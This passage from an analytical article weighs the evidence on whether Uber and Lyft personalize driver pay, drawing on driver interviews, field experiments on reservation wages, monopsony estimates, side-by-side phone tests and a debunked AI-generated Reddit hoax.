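Most of his answer fits Uber's explanation, because it is about which trips to show to whom. The remark about point estimates fits less well, but it could have an innocent meaning. Uber pays more when the driver has farther to go to reach the rider, so each estimate depends on the driver's location even if the software uses no other information about the driver. We can't tell from one spoken sentence which he meant. His answer is much better evidence of what Uber can do. The company can see which trips each driver accepts, finds patterns in those choices and intends to use them in dispatch.

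Drivers' "preferences" are also hard to infer from the trips they accept. One driver may accept a $7 local trip because it keeps her near her children's school, and another because his rent is due tomorrow. Their acceptance histories look the same, so software that sends trips to the drivers most likely to accept them would send more $7 trips to both. Uber could describe this as giving drivers the trips they want, but that would be true only of the first driver.

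Hubert Horan, a transport analyst, argues from Uber's accounts that the company tailors pay to the least each driver will take. According to Computer Weekly, he calculates that Uber kept 21% of customers' payments in the third quarter of 2021 and 28% in the first quarter of 2023. By his figures, the amount left for drivers fell from 79 to 72 cents of each dollar, a drop of about 9%. The accounts support the claim that Uber's margin grew, but they don't show that it tailored pay to individual drivers, because lowering its offers to everyone could have produced the same figures.

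### Lyft's replies

Lyft responded to the same radio interview by calling Dubal's paper "biased" and saying it relied on cherry-picked data and debunked anecdotes. Michigan Public reports no statement from Lyft about which data the company uses to set pay, so Lyft's published answer is narrower than Uber's.

Lyft guarantees that drivers get at least 70% of each week's rider payments after external fees. This limits how far Lyft could personalize pay but doesn't rule it out. If Ana's passengers pay a total of $800 after fees in a week and Ben's pay the same, Lyft could pay Ana $680 and Ben the minimum of $560. The minimum also depends on what riders pay, so a driver whose passengers were charged less is guaranteed less for the same work.

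### Dubal's fieldwork

Dubal's article draws on more than eight years of research among Uber and Lyft drivers organizing for better conditions, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. She began in 2014, after the first protest outside Uber's headquarters, and spent thousands of hours at drivers' meetings and protests, on group calls and texts, in government hearings and in individual conversations. She also took part, and spoke at hearings when drivers asked her to. Most of the drivers appear under pseudonyms.

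Veena Dubal defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying individual workers different hourly wages for "broadly similar work", using changing formulas and detailed data on location, individual behavior, demand, supply or other factors. The definition also covers decisions about who gets which job. It is much broader than personalized pay, because pay that varies with market conditions can also meet it.

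Uber and Dubal can therefore both be right. When a draft of the article circulated in January 2023, Uber said that its central premise about upfront fares was "simply wrong" and denied tailoring each fare to the least a driver might accept. Dubal raises that possibility only with a "perhaps". Most of her argument is about pay that workers cannot predict or compare, which Uber's denial about the inputs to fares does not address.

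Dubal's evidence that pay is fitted to the individual driver is thinner. An organizer with Rideshare Drivers United told her that drivers in the same area see different surge amounts, so that one might have 8 when the median is 10, and that nobody knows why. The organizer described a difference but gave no evidence of its cause. Dubal also relies on the communications researcher Aaron Shapiro, who reviewed management research on platforms and, by her account, reported that companies calculate the pay needed to attract enough workers to a particular area. That calculation requires data on how drivers respond as a group. The research she cites for it does not establish her further claim that surges and bonuses must be personalized to each driver.

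Drivers have suspicions about how apps assign rides, but it is hard for them to confirm these from their own experience. One driver, Domingo, had finished 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus. He then waited 45 minutes for the last ride, at ten at night in a popular area. He felt that the app was passing him over for drivers who were further from their bonuses, though he told Dubal he had no way to verify it. The same complaint came up 28 times in her interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022.

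Uber has a plausible motive to withhold the final ride before a bonus, since giving it to another driver could save the company $100. But if requests reach a driver at random, every 15 minutes on average, about one wait in 20 will last at least 45 minutes, and a driver is far more likely to remember a long wait just before a bonus. Someone with access to Uber's records could settle the matter by comparing waits before a final bonus ride with waits at the same place and hour for drivers with no bonus at stake. A count of complaints is not enough because it leaves out the final rides that arrived promptly.

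Dubal makes a stronger point with Uber's own research. Jonathan Hall, Uber's chief economist, and four coauthors reported that women driving for Uber earned about 7% less than men, although neither the pay formula nor the dispatch algorithm used gender. They traced the gap to driving speed, experience with the app, and differences in surge and idle time. Dubal answers that Uber chose a pay structure that rewards those things. The study shows that keeping a characteristic out of the software does not make pay equal, so Uber's 2023 list of excluded inputs does not rule out unequal pay. The study dates from 2020, before upfront pay, and does not show that Uber fits pay to reservation wages.

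Lyft's complaint about anecdotes is partly justified when drivers estimate their own earnings. A study by Rideshare Drivers United and the National Equity Atlas, based on records from 55 California drivers in late 2021, put average pay at $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits. Moore recalls presenting the result to 65 drivers, none of whom believed it until they had worked through their own numbers. They had overestimated their pay, which made the companies look better. Drivers can usually report the amount of an offer on the screen accurately, but their estimates of average earnings over months of fuel, repairs and waiting are much less reliable.

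Dubal notes that drivers took up the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" after she posted her draft online. A driver who now uses the term to explain a low offer may be repeating a theory heard from other drivers, so these explanations cannot be assumed to be independent observations.

### Eleven British workers

Sharp's collection for the Trades Union Congress, published in April 2026, presents interviews with eight Uber drivers and three food couriers. The interviews came from Worker Info Exchange, its sister foundation and researchers at Nottingham Trent University. The foundation is suing Uber over dynamic pay. Sharp does not explain how the eleven workers were chosen and includes no reply from the companies.

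The clearest claim of personalized pay comes from Claude, who has delivered for Deliveroo and Uber Eats in the Midlands. He says that "if you keep accepting £3…it will always come to you with £3." But he also describes the app sending one order to 20 or more couriers and giving it to whoever accepts first. That would keep pay low without any personalization, because on a slow night somebody will take £3. A courier who accepts £3 orders would keep seeing them under either system. Sharp concludes that Claude's account illustrates how platforms use acceptance histories to set pay, but the account shows only that Claude believes they do.

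Some of what the drivers found suspicious matches the companies' own explanations. Mohammed, a driver in Lincoln, noticed that Uber might offer £3.90 to a driver close to the passenger but £7 to him when he was 10 or 20 minutes away. He now seeks out distant pickups, although this means driving two or three times as many miles. Uber openly counts the distance to the pickup, so the pattern is real and can be explained without secret profiling of drivers. Uber's method also sometimes gives drivers a reason to be far from passengers.

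Vladimir, an Uber driver in London, accepts only about 18% of his offers. If Uber raised a driver's fares after refusals, he should benefit, yet he still complains of offers of £7 or £8 for six miles. His complaint is weak evidence against personalized pay, because he cannot see what Uber would have offered him if he had refused less often.

Several drivers believe that Uber punishes refusals in another way. Kola and Maryan say that it sends less work to drivers who turn down too many jobs, and Hassan says that Uber has phoned him to ask why he was not taking more trips. A driver who expects a long wait after refusing £7 has more reason to accept it. If the drivers are right, Uber is lowering their reservation wages (the lowest pay they will accept) as well as learning them, and could cut pay even if it made everyone the same offers.

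The report is more convincing when it describes the work. Mohammed's earnings for the same hours vary by hundreds of pounds from week to week. Hassan, who keeps careful records, used to make about £1,200 a week and now makes closer to £900 if he works very hard. Zara avoids night shifts because she does not feel safe, so she misses the hours when surge pay is often highest. Pay that responds only to the market therefore still puts some women at a disadvantage.

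The Trades Union Congress wants the government to end dynamic pay by 2029 and return to rates based on time and distance. It argues that the system moves risk onto workers "regardless of whether any individual pricing decision is designed" to do so. That argument does not depend on pay being personalized, and the interviews support it. Sharp also writes that dynamic pay works by continually testing what workers will accept, which none of the eleven interviewees was in a position to observe.

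### The "desperation score"

In January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claiming to be a software engineer at an unnamed food delivery company alleged that the company gave each driver a "desperation score" based on when and how readily they accepted orders. According to the post, drivers who logged on late and took every $3 order would score high, and the app would stop showing them well-paid orders. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views.

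Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* recounts how Casey Newton, the journalist behind the newsletter, checked the evidence he got from the poster. After Newton contacted them, the poster sent him a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and then an 18-page technical document, marked confidential and full of charts and formulas. The document fooled him at first, but it backed up every allegation in the post, including ones that didn't belong in a technical paper, such as evading regulators. It also proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying. Newton then asked Google's Gemini about the badge, and Gemini found the hidden watermark that Google adds to AI-generated images. When he asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster said goodbye and later deleted the account they had been using to talk.

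The Verge examined the badge separately and also thought it looked AI-generated. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* reports that The Verge noticed the badge read "Uber Eats", when an employee's would read "Uber". Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had already treated the allegations as credible by then.

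The companies' denials did little to expose the hoax. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, wrote that the post did not describe his company and that he would fire anyone who tolerated such a culture. Uber Eats also denied the allegations. Both denials were true as far as anyone knows, but readers could not distinguish them from a guilty company's denials. Uber's 2023 statement would not have helped either, because it covered only how Uber calculates fares, and the supposed score decided which orders a driver saw.

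The fabrication removes one piece of evidence that platforms score their workers this way, but it doesn't show that none do. A former ride-hail engineer told Newton that companies run experiments and write up the results in narrowly focused documents, rather than setting out plans to exploit people. A genuine leak would more likely be a dull report on one test, with dates and a colleague who could confirm it. It would show what one team had tried, but an auditor would still have to find out whether the company put it into use.

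## Field experiments and platform data on the lowest pay workers accept

Economists with access to Uber's data have shown that a platform could estimate, at least in part, the lowest pay each driver will accept (their reservation wage). Between 2016 and 2018, Uber raised pay for randomly chosen drivers, and the economists used their responses to estimate how much an hour had to pay for drivers to work it and how many hours of driving Uber would lose by paying less. The experiments all took place under the old rate card, so they can't show how Uber sets upfront pay now.

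### What an hour of driving has to pay

Chen, Ding and colleagues followed 333,172 drivers in Boston, Chicago and San Francisco for *Reservation Wages and Workers’ Valuation of Job Flexibility* (2025, first circulated in 2020). Uber guaranteed drivers a minimum surge multiplier during certain hours announced in advance. Twice a week, it randomly chose some drivers to receive a guarantee 0.1 higher than the rest. For example, if most drivers were guaranteed 1.1 times the normal fare on Monday morning, the chosen drivers were guaranteed 1.2 times. Drivers received the guarantee or the actual surge, whichever was higher, so the average gain was only about 40 cents an hour, or 1.8%.

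Records of when a driver works show when her reservation wage is below the going pay, but not by how much. The experiment allows the difference to be estimated in dollars. On average, an extra $10 an hour raised the share of drivers working in a given hour by 1.4 percentage points, from about 5.3%. So if 5.3% of a group drives at 6 p.m. and 3.9% at 4 a.m. for the same expected pay, matching the evening turnout at 4 a.m. would take roughly $10 an hour more. The study's full model makes such estimates for every hour of the week. It also allows for the cost of starting a shift and uses drivers' working patterns to sort them into three types: occasional, full-time and evening.

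Reservation wages varied a lot by time of day and by driver. The average driver's was fairly low during the day, began to climb in the late evening, peaked at about 4 a.m. and fell until 9 a.m. Weekdays and weekends differed by only a few percent. At the same hour of the same day, women's reservation wages were on average 106% higher than men's, and occasional drivers' were much higher than full-time drivers'. These figures are for hourly earnings before fuel and other car costs. They don't measure the lowest fare a driver would take for one trip, which also depends on where the trip goes and what might come next.

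Without the random raises, a comparison of pay and work across hours understates drivers' response to pay by about 30%, probably because pay tends to be high when driving is unpleasant, as in bad weather. A platform can avoid this bias by varying pay at random, which an outside auditor usually can't do.

Chen, Ding and colleagues suggest that a company could use these patterns to design better driver incentives. For example, it might offer a bonus to occasional drivers, who need higher pay to start driving, but not to full-time drivers, who would be working anyway. They do not propose individual fares, and they estimate reservation wages for types of driver, not for each person. John List, a coauthor, has been chief economist at both Uber and Lyft.

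### Drivers who could switch to Lyft

Economists measure monopsony power with the elasticity of labor supply, which is like the elasticity of acceptance but is based on hours worked. If a 10% raise brings 8% more hours, the elasticity is 0.8.

For *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap*, Caldwell and Oehlsen (2018) offered random samples of Uber drivers in Boston and Houston a week without Uber's fee. On $100 of fares, a driver who normally paid a 28% fee would keep $100 instead of $72, a raise of 39%. For drivers on the lowest fee, the raise was 25%.

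Some of these drivers could work only for Uber, because Lyft did not accept their older cars or was not operating in Houston during the first experiment there. They drove 8% more hours for a 10% raise. Drivers who could also work for Lyft increased their Uber hours by 12.8% for the same raise, probably because they moved hours from Lyft.

Chen, Ding and colleagues, however, found that their results hardly changed when they looked only at drivers whose cars were too old for Lyft. Both findings could be right, because a driver might well drop Lyft for a week to earn 25% more on Uber but not to earn another 40 cents an hour.

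The studies also disagree about whether men or women respond more to a raise, so they give platforms no consistent basis for paying one sex less. In Houston before Lyft returned, women drove 7% more for a 10% raise and men only 3% more. Men were slightly more responsive in Caldwell and Oehlsen's data on Uber bonuses from another city, and in the surge experiment. Access to Lyft raised both sexes' responses by about the same amount, so Caldwell and Oehlsen conclude that platforms have little reason to pay equally productive men and women differently.

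About 40% of drivers did not take up the free week. Caldwell and Oehlsen think many drivers ignore some of Uber's frequent messages, and some may not have wanted to take part in research. In *Uber vs. Taxi*, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2017) similarly found that many Boston drivers turned down a cheap deal that would have left them better off. A platform that treated every refusal as a sign of a high reservation wage would overestimate the lowest pay many of these drivers would accept.

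Caldwell and Oehlsen disclose that Caldwell had Uber's data under an agreement between the company and MIT, and that Oehlsen is a former Uber employee. Before the paper's release, outside parties could review it only to check for confidential information.

### From elasticity to a pay cut

The standard monopsony formula is the one that gave the best common offer for a trip, applied to hourly pay. With V for what an extra hour of driving is worth to the platform after other costs, and e for the elasticity of labor supply, the most profitable pay is

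w = V × e/(1 + e).

The markdown is the share of V that the driver does not get, 1/(1 + e). Suppose V is $30. For drivers who can work only for Uber, e is 0.8, so the platform pays $13.33, a markdown of 56%. For drivers who can also use Lyft, e is 1.28, so it pays $16.84, a markdown of 44%.

*Outside Options and Labor Supply* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2026), the newest version of the study, reports that access to one competitor cuts the implied markdown from 68% to about 50%. Under the formula, those markdowns correspond to elasticities of about 0.47 and 1. *Examining the market power of on-demand labor platforms in the gig economy* (Works, 2018) describes research by Arindrajit Dube and colleagues, later published in 2020, that found elasticities of only about 0.1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

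The formula assumes that the platform maximizes its current profit and offers everyone in a group the same pay, and that rivals don't react. Applying it to these estimates also requires assuming that drivers would respond to a permanent pay cut as they did to a one-week raise. This last assumption is doubtful. Drivers can work extra hours in the week of higher pay and rest the next, which inflates the one-week response. But a one-week experiment doesn't capture how many drivers would find other work in the months after a lasting cut, or how far new sign-ups would fall.

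The second problem seems to be the bigger one. Uber's fee in these experiments was between 20% and 28% of the fare, and even with the separate booking fee that passengers paid, Uber took far less than 68%. Either Uber was using only part of its power over pay, or drivers respond to pay much more strongly in the long run than within a week.

### Working backward from Uber's commission

Fisher takes the second view and estimates the long-run elasticity from Uber's choices. The method starts with an average trip around 2017, which cost the passenger $11.40. The driver received about $7.50 after the booking fee and Uber's 25% commission. Insurance, taxes and payment processing took another 18% of the passenger's price.

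Fisher then uses the model to calculate what share drivers would keep if the platform had no power over them. That share depends on how passengers weigh price against waiting time, which Fisher estimates from experiments where Uber changed its prices at random and tracked how busy drivers were six months later. The estimated share is about 81%, or $9.30 on the average trip. Actual pay was 19% lower than that, which gives the elasticity of about 4.3.

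Returning that 19% to drivers would raise their hourly earnings by a smaller proportion than their pay per trip. When a cap lowers the platform's commission, the platform raises fares, passengers take fewer trips, and drivers spend more of their time without a passenger. Fisher simulates a cap 15 percentage points below Uber's actual commission and finds that hourly earnings rise by 14%, from $14.72 to $16.72. Actual earnings would then be about 12% below the capped level, somewhat less than the 15% in the paper's summary.

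Even 14% looks too high, because the simulation holds the platform's price response constant, while under the model's own formula it gets stronger as the platform's share shrinks. When the simulation accounts for this, fares nearly double instead of rising by about half, and the gain in hourly earnings falls to roughly 9%.

The estimate also depends heavily on its inputs. Fisher's simulated gain rises from 2% to 34% when the assumed commission rises from 29% to 39% of the passenger's payment and other costs fall from 23% to 13%. The method also assumes that Uber was maximizing profit. If Uber was instead holding its commission down to attract drivers, the true elasticity is lower than 4.3 and Uber had more power over pay than the estimate implies. Castillo's evidence of low prices in Houston makes this a real possibility.

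Fisher checks the model against Seattle, which set minimum trip pay per mile and minute in 2021. The model implies that drivers' earnings per hour online would fall by 11%, and Uber reported a fall of 10%. The match is encouraging, but the calculation takes Uber's 40% fare increase as given, so it tests only part of the model. The 40% and 10% figures also both come from Uber.

Most of the inputs to Fisher's model come from papers by researchers who had private access to Uber's data, which Fisher did not. Outsiders can estimate Uber's power over pay in 2017 because Uber let some researchers publish. Such a model takes a fixed commission as an input, and upfront pay has none.

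### What a platform would gain from paying groups differently

Paying drivers less if they can't use Lyft, as with the $13.33 and $16.84 above, would raise a platform's profit only slightly. Suppose that if everyone earned $15 an hour, half of all hours would come from drivers who can use Lyft and half from those who can't. The platform's best single rate is then $15.30. Switching to separate rates would cut pay by $1.97 an hour for drivers who can't use Lyft and raise it by $1.54 for the others, but would increase profit by only 1.4%.

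This is because the single rate already captures most of the available profit. Reservation wages vary widely within both groups, so knowing a driver's group does little to help the platform predict that driver's reservation wage. In the earlier example of one offer to one driver, knowing each driver's exact reservation wage nearly doubled the platform's earnings. A platform would therefore need to predict individual choices quite well to make much money from personalized pay, even though cruder methods could change some drivers' pay by more than 10%.

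*Learning Personalized Utility Functions for Drivers in Ride-hailing Systems Using Ensemble Hypernetworks* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a particular driver will decline a particular request, and how a higher fare would change that. In one comparison, two drivers had declined requests with identical pay. The model predicted that the older driver was more likely to accept requests in general and that the younger one was more sensitive to the fare. Raising the fare in the model until it predicts an acceptance would give an estimate of each driver's reservation wage for that trip. But the comparison shows only predictions, and a model trained on past choices can be wrong in the same way as the plain comparison of pay and hours.

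### Bonuses that already differed between drivers

Uber did vary one part of pay from driver to driver. Caldwell and Oehlsen analyze a bonus program that ran in a large American city in the second half of 2017. The program was much like the Quests that drivers complain about, and paid a lump sum to drivers who reached a target number of trips. The targets and amounts varied between drivers, and some drivers got no offer in a given week.

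Drivers with the same target in the same week could be promised either a high or a low amount. Caldwell and Oehlsen found that drivers with high and low offers were statistically indistinguishable after accounting for past driving, and they treat the assignment as random. The unequal Quests that drivers described to Dubal could therefore have come from chance alone.

Uber probably set targets partly by how much each person usually drove, since women completed fewer trips on average and were concentrated in the program's lower groups. Uber has a reason to do this, because a bonus for 40 trips may get ten more trips from a driver who usually does 30 but none from one who always does 60. Many drivers stopped at exactly 40 trips when that was their target, and more did so when the bonus was high.

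If Uber based the targets on drivers' past driving, it was personalizing pay. It could do this without estimating anyone's reservation wage, because it would need only a record of each driver's weekly trips.

Published field experiments on personalized driver bonuses seem to be scarce for 2025 and 2026, but research on how to target incentives continues. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (2026) models a platform that sets bonuses by zone to maximize its operating profit. It recommends offering bonuses where drivers will respond and their arrival will lead to valuable matches, rather than wherever drivers are scarce. Two equally short-staffed neighborhoods could get different bonuses because drivers near one are more willing to move. This is not personalized pay, since everyone in a zone gets the same bonus, but the platform still uses its knowledge of how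 drivers respond to decide whom to pay more. The paper leaves the effects on drivers' earnings to future work.

Drivers may also change their behavior as they learn how a platform sets pay. When Lyft introduced its weekly minimum share of rider payments in 2024, it also began giving drivers more information about their earnings on each ride. Li and colleagues used the staggered rollout to compare a major urban market with its suburbs, across 47 million rides. They found that the guarantee and the added information had separate effects on how much drivers engaged with the platform, and some evidence that drivers used the information strategically. Reservation wages estimated from choices drivers made before such a change might be out of date.

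None of these studies shows Uber or Lyft using a driver's reservation wage or elasticity to set the base offer for a trip. The Uber experiments added random raises or bonuses to a published formula that was the same for every driver in a city, apart from differences in the company's fee. To find out whether upfront offers depend on the driver, a researcher would have to compare the offers several drivers get for the same trip.

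## Offering the same trip to several people at once

A paired test comes closest to checking directly whether pay is personalized. Several drivers sit together with their apps open, wait for the same trip to appear on more than one phone, and compare the pay offered. The trip, hour, weather and supply of other drivers are the same for all of them, so nobody has to estimate how each affects pay. Comparing offers also avoids a problem with comparing completed trips, where one driver can average less than another just because he accepts more offers.

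The drivers can compare only the trips that several of them are offered. If the software sends Ana the well-paid trips and Ben the poorly paid ones, but each trip would pay either driver the same, a paired test will not detect the unequal assignment.

### Forty-three accounts in one spot

This method predates upfront pay. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Chen, Mislove and Wilson studied surge pricing with 43 passenger accounts run by a script that imitated the app. They set all 43 to the same random location for an hour and repeated this over several days in Manhattan and San Francisco. Every account saw the same cars, waiting times and surge multiplier.

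In April 2015 that changed, and accounts in the same area at the same moment sometimes got different multipliers. The odd multipliers usually lasted 20 to 30 seconds, and about 90% of the time only one account had one. They were always left over from the previous five-minute period and turned up on accounts at random, though a passenger comparing screens with a friend could easily have mistaken them for personalized pricing. When the researchers sent Uber their logs, its engineers traced the problem to a bug that gave random customers out-of-date multipliers. The researchers could see the pattern because they had readings every five seconds for weeks, whereas a few screenshots would have shown only that prices differed.

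### Seven drivers at one table

Drivers began comparing offers themselves once upfront pay arrived. In 2023, NPR's *When your boss is an algorithm* reported that two brothers had opened their Uber apps in the same room and seen nearly identical jobs, but one was offered slightly more, and they could only guess why.

The best-known test took place in West Hollywood. More Perfect Union, a labor-focused news outlet, ran it with The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers, and Moore (2024), in *The Game is Rigged*, was writing about the video by that fall. Seven drivers from the Los Angeles area laid their phones on a table, refreshed their apps and watched the requests come in. Gardner reports these results:

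| | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | About 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Rides compared | 46 | 32 |
| Rides with unequal offers | 29 (63%) | 31 (97%) |
| Average gap when offers differed | $0.12 | $1.54 |

Gardner does not explain how the team determined that two offers were for the same ride. Presumably the drivers matched the pickup, destination and time on their screens. He also doesn't report whether the offers appeared all at once, as they would on Trip Radar, or on one phone after another as each driver declined. The timing matters because a platform may raise its offer after a refusal without knowing anything about either driver, as in the earlier example of a platform that tries two drivers in turn.

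The Uber gaps are small and look a lot like noise, averaging 7 cents when two drivers' offers differed and 15 cents when more than three did. Random variation would produce roughly this pattern, because the gap between the highest and lowest offer grows with the number of offers compared. If each offer varied at random with a standard deviation of 6.2 cents, two offers would differ by 7 cents on average, and the highest and lowest of four to seven offers would be 13 to 17 cents apart. Random variation explains the other 17 rides less well, since everyone who saw them got the same offer. Software that calculates a separate wage for each driver explains them even less well, because it would rarely produce identical amounts.

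None of this rules out personalization at Uber. Seven drivers with similar habits could get similar offers even from software that tracks each driver's reservation wage. The most useful missing figure is how often each driver got the low offer. If Ana and Ben were offered the same ten rides at different pay and Ben's offer was lower every time, chance would be a poor explanation, because the probability of one of them getting all ten low offers by chance is about one in 500.

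Sergio Avedian, who helped run the test, told Gardner that the idea is to save a penny on each of Uber's 2.7 billion trips a quarter. That would come to $27 million a quarter, but only if the software lowers average pay per trip by a penny. If it pays Ana 6 cents more than before and Ben 6 cents less, Uber saves nothing.

Lyft's gaps are too large to dismiss this way, but part of the difference may come from bonuses. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* puts the largest Lyft differences at $3 to $4 "after bonuses", but also lists promotions among the things the test controlled for. If the Lyft totals include a bonus that only some drivers had, the drivers still got unequal pay for the same trip, but their pay before bonuses may have been the same.

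Later driver tests with published figures seem to be rare. In July 2025, San Francisco Public Press reported that drivers had put their phones on one table and seen unequal offers from both Uber and Lyft, but it gave no counts or amounts and may have been referring to the West Hollywood session. The article was mainly about a report by two campaign groups, PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising, based on a survey of 2,552 Uber drivers recruited through Facebook advertisements. Uber called the report's methodology vague and its sample unrepresentative, and said it did not properly account for part-time drivers, who Uber says are the majority. The survey did exclude anyone driving less than ten hours a week, so this is a fair criticism of its averages. But it doesn't apply to the phone comparisons, which can show that drivers get different offers for the same trip even if those drivers aren't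 typical.

### Other reasons for unequal offers

Even a clear gap between two drivers' offers has several possible explanations besides personalization. One is that two phones may receive the same trip a few seconds apart, and conditions change from second to second.

Pickup distance can also make offers differ, because Uber pays more to a driver who has farther to go. Seating the drivers at one table mostly removes this difference, but Consumer Reports notes that, by Uber's account, GPS errors can make side-by-side phones seem up to 32 feet apart. At Uber's old San Francisco rate of 91 cents a mile, 32 feet is worth about half a cent. But if the error puts one phone on the wrong side of a one-way street and adds 20 seconds to the route, the old rate of 39 cents a minute would add 13 cents, about the average Uber gap in West Hollywood. A gap of $1.54 would take about four extra minutes at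 the same rate, which is hard to attribute to GPS error.

Drivers' cars and bonuses can differ too. For example, Uber pays an extra $1 per ride for electric vehicles, and a driver who qualifies for a higher class of service may see the price of a different product for what looks like the same trip.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the company is running an experiment. *FairFare* (2025), a paper about a tool that collects drivers' trip records, cites Uber's acknowledgment on its website that it may test pricing in ways the site does not describe. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) also mentions A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product, and reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns from the results. If Uber randomly put Ana in a group that gets 3% less for a month, she would see lower offers than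 Ben on every trip, whichever phone she used, even though nothing in her history caused it.

### Consumer Reports and the price of a ride

The largest recent paired test compared customer prices, not worker pay. In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check prices on 15 Uber routes and 15 Lyft routes across 17 states. Volunteers checked each route within about six minutes of one another, often within the same minute. The median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4%. For an 18-mile Lyft trip across Kansas City, about half of the 55 volunteers saw prices of roughly $40, while seven saw prices under $31 and six saw prices from about $50 to $65.

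Discounts account for much of the spread. Eighteen volunteers priced an Uber ride in the Phoenix area at 5:47 p.m. and saw base prices of roughly $55 to $60, a difference of 9%. Thirteen of them got discounts, and the final prices ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a difference of 38%. Both companies acknowledge using personal data to target discounts but deny personalizing base fares. Consumer Reports does not dispute the denials, but it questions whether market forces alone explain the differences. The 42.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how far base fares depend on the rider, and it is even weaker evidence about drivers' offers, which Uber calculates separately.

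Uber replied that the test may have changed the prices it was measuring, because a burst of fare requests can look like a spike in demand. Patil (2026), who runs Lyft's marketplace, writes in *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing* that Lyft's algorithm likewise treats several people checking one route at once as a surge in demand and changes prices.

Some older evidence counts against this. In the 2015 surge audit, Chen and colleagues left their 43 accounts for an hour in places where they expected no surge, such as residential neighborhoods at 4 a.m., and the multiplier never changed. Wilson, one of the three researchers, told Consumer Reports that a few dozen people were unlikely to have caused such a dramatic effect. But Uber's software has changed a lot since 2015, and Patil is describing Lyft's current software, so a burst could well have moved some base prices.

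On a Lyft route in Atlanta, 37 volunteers recorded prices in the same minute, and the base prices fell into two main groups, at about $12.93 and $14.99. If the price jumped partway through that minute, everyone who checked before the jump would have seen the lower price and everyone who checked after it the higher one. If the price depended on the rider, both prices would have appeared throughout the minute. The screenshots show the time only to the minute, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart. Uber also says it briefly holds each fare it quotes, so a later screenshot may show an earlier price.

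The companies are in a better position to check. On June 16, Uber said it could not match the quotes to its own records with the data it had from Consumer Reports. By June 25, according to a correction on the Consumer Reports article, Uber had used anonymized data to identify the volunteers and their quotes. It could now put the Uber quotes in order, to the second, and publish the result. Even a perfect match would not explain the discounts, because a surge in demand is no reason to take $8.24 off one person's fare and nothing off another's.

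Uber's second objection, that the gap between the highest and lowest price exaggerates outliers, is largely right. One volunteer had mistakenly set the app to Uber Reserve, a service that usually costs more. When Consumer Reports removed that person's five prices, the median gap fell from 49.8% to 42.4%. The gap also tends to grow with the number of volunteers. If prices vary at random with a standard deviation of 5%, two people's prices will differ by about 6% on average, and the highest and lowest of 50 people's prices by about 22%. Consumer Reports compared groups of prices instead of single ones, which should help, but the five mistaken prices still changed the result.

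Uber prefers to point out that over 80% of the original fares it saw were within 5% of the median. This figure leaves out discounts and could still be true if one rider in ten paid double. A fairer summary would give the typical difference between two volunteers' original fares and, separately, between their discounts. It would also show whether the same people paid more on route after route.

### A better test for drivers

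A better test of driver pay would first measure how much offers vary when the driver stays the same. A cooperating passenger requests the same trip several times, a minute or two apart, and the researchers record each offer to Ana's account. If her own offers vary by 10 cents, a 12-cent gap between her offer and Ben's means little. If her offers climb steadily, the software may be raising its offer after each refusal.

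Next, each driver signs in on another driver's phone and moves to another seat. If the low offers stay with a phone or a seat, the likely cause is GPS or a slow connection. If they follow Ben's account, the cause is something about the account. With four drivers, four rounds are enough for every account to use every phone and every seat once. In each round, the researchers randomize the order in which drivers log on and film all the screens against one clock to establish who saw each trip first. Everyone drives the same class of car, and the researchers record bonuses separately from the offer.

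Consumer Reports put riders and drivers side by side in Portland, Oregon, to measure Uber's take rate. Uber objected that drivers earn less than usual when they have almost no pickup distance. That is a reasonable objection to an estimate of Uber's average take rate, but short pickups don't bias a comparison between drivers as long as they are equally short for all of them.

These steps can link a gap to an account, but they can't show whether the driver's behavior caused it. To test whether acceptance history is responsible, the researchers have to change it. For two weeks, they could have a randomly chosen half of the drivers accept nearly every offer while the rest refuse anything below a set amount, with everyone working the same hours in the same area. Random assignment matters because drivers who already refuse a lot may also have newer cars or more experience. Both groups would need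 compensation, since one takes bad trips and the other waits longer. The drivers would then sit together and compare their offers for the same trip. If the software tracks reservation wages, those who accepted nearly everything should get lower offers. After the groups switch roles for two weeks, the gap should reverse.

The session itself can bias the comparison by changing drivers' acceptance histories. A driver who turns down 46 trips in a row to keep watching the screen no longer has the history of someone who accepts everything. In 2021, Uber used California drivers' last ten requests to decide who saw fares in advance. With a window that short, ten refusals would erase an acceptance history that took two weeks to build. Researchers don't know what window, if any, the pay software uses, so many short sessions would be better than one long one.

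### How many offers it takes

The number of offers depends on the size of the gap the researchers want to detect and on how much offers vary anyway. Suppose they want to detect a gap of 25 cents between the two groups, and offers have a standard deviation of $1. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding one that is (the power). The standard formula for the number of offers in each group is

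n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation, δ is the gap, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.25, n is about 251. Detecting a gap of 10 cents would take about 1,570 offers per group, while halving the standard deviation to 50 cents would cut the original 251 to 63.

Showing both groups the same trips greatly reduces the number of trips needed. Much of the $1 variation probably comes from the trips themselves, and it cancels out when the researchers subtract one driver's offer from another's for the same trip. If the two offers have a correlation of 0.9, about 25 shared trips are enough. Collecting them would take less than half an hour at the pace of the West Hollywood session, which was roughly one shared Uber ride a minute.

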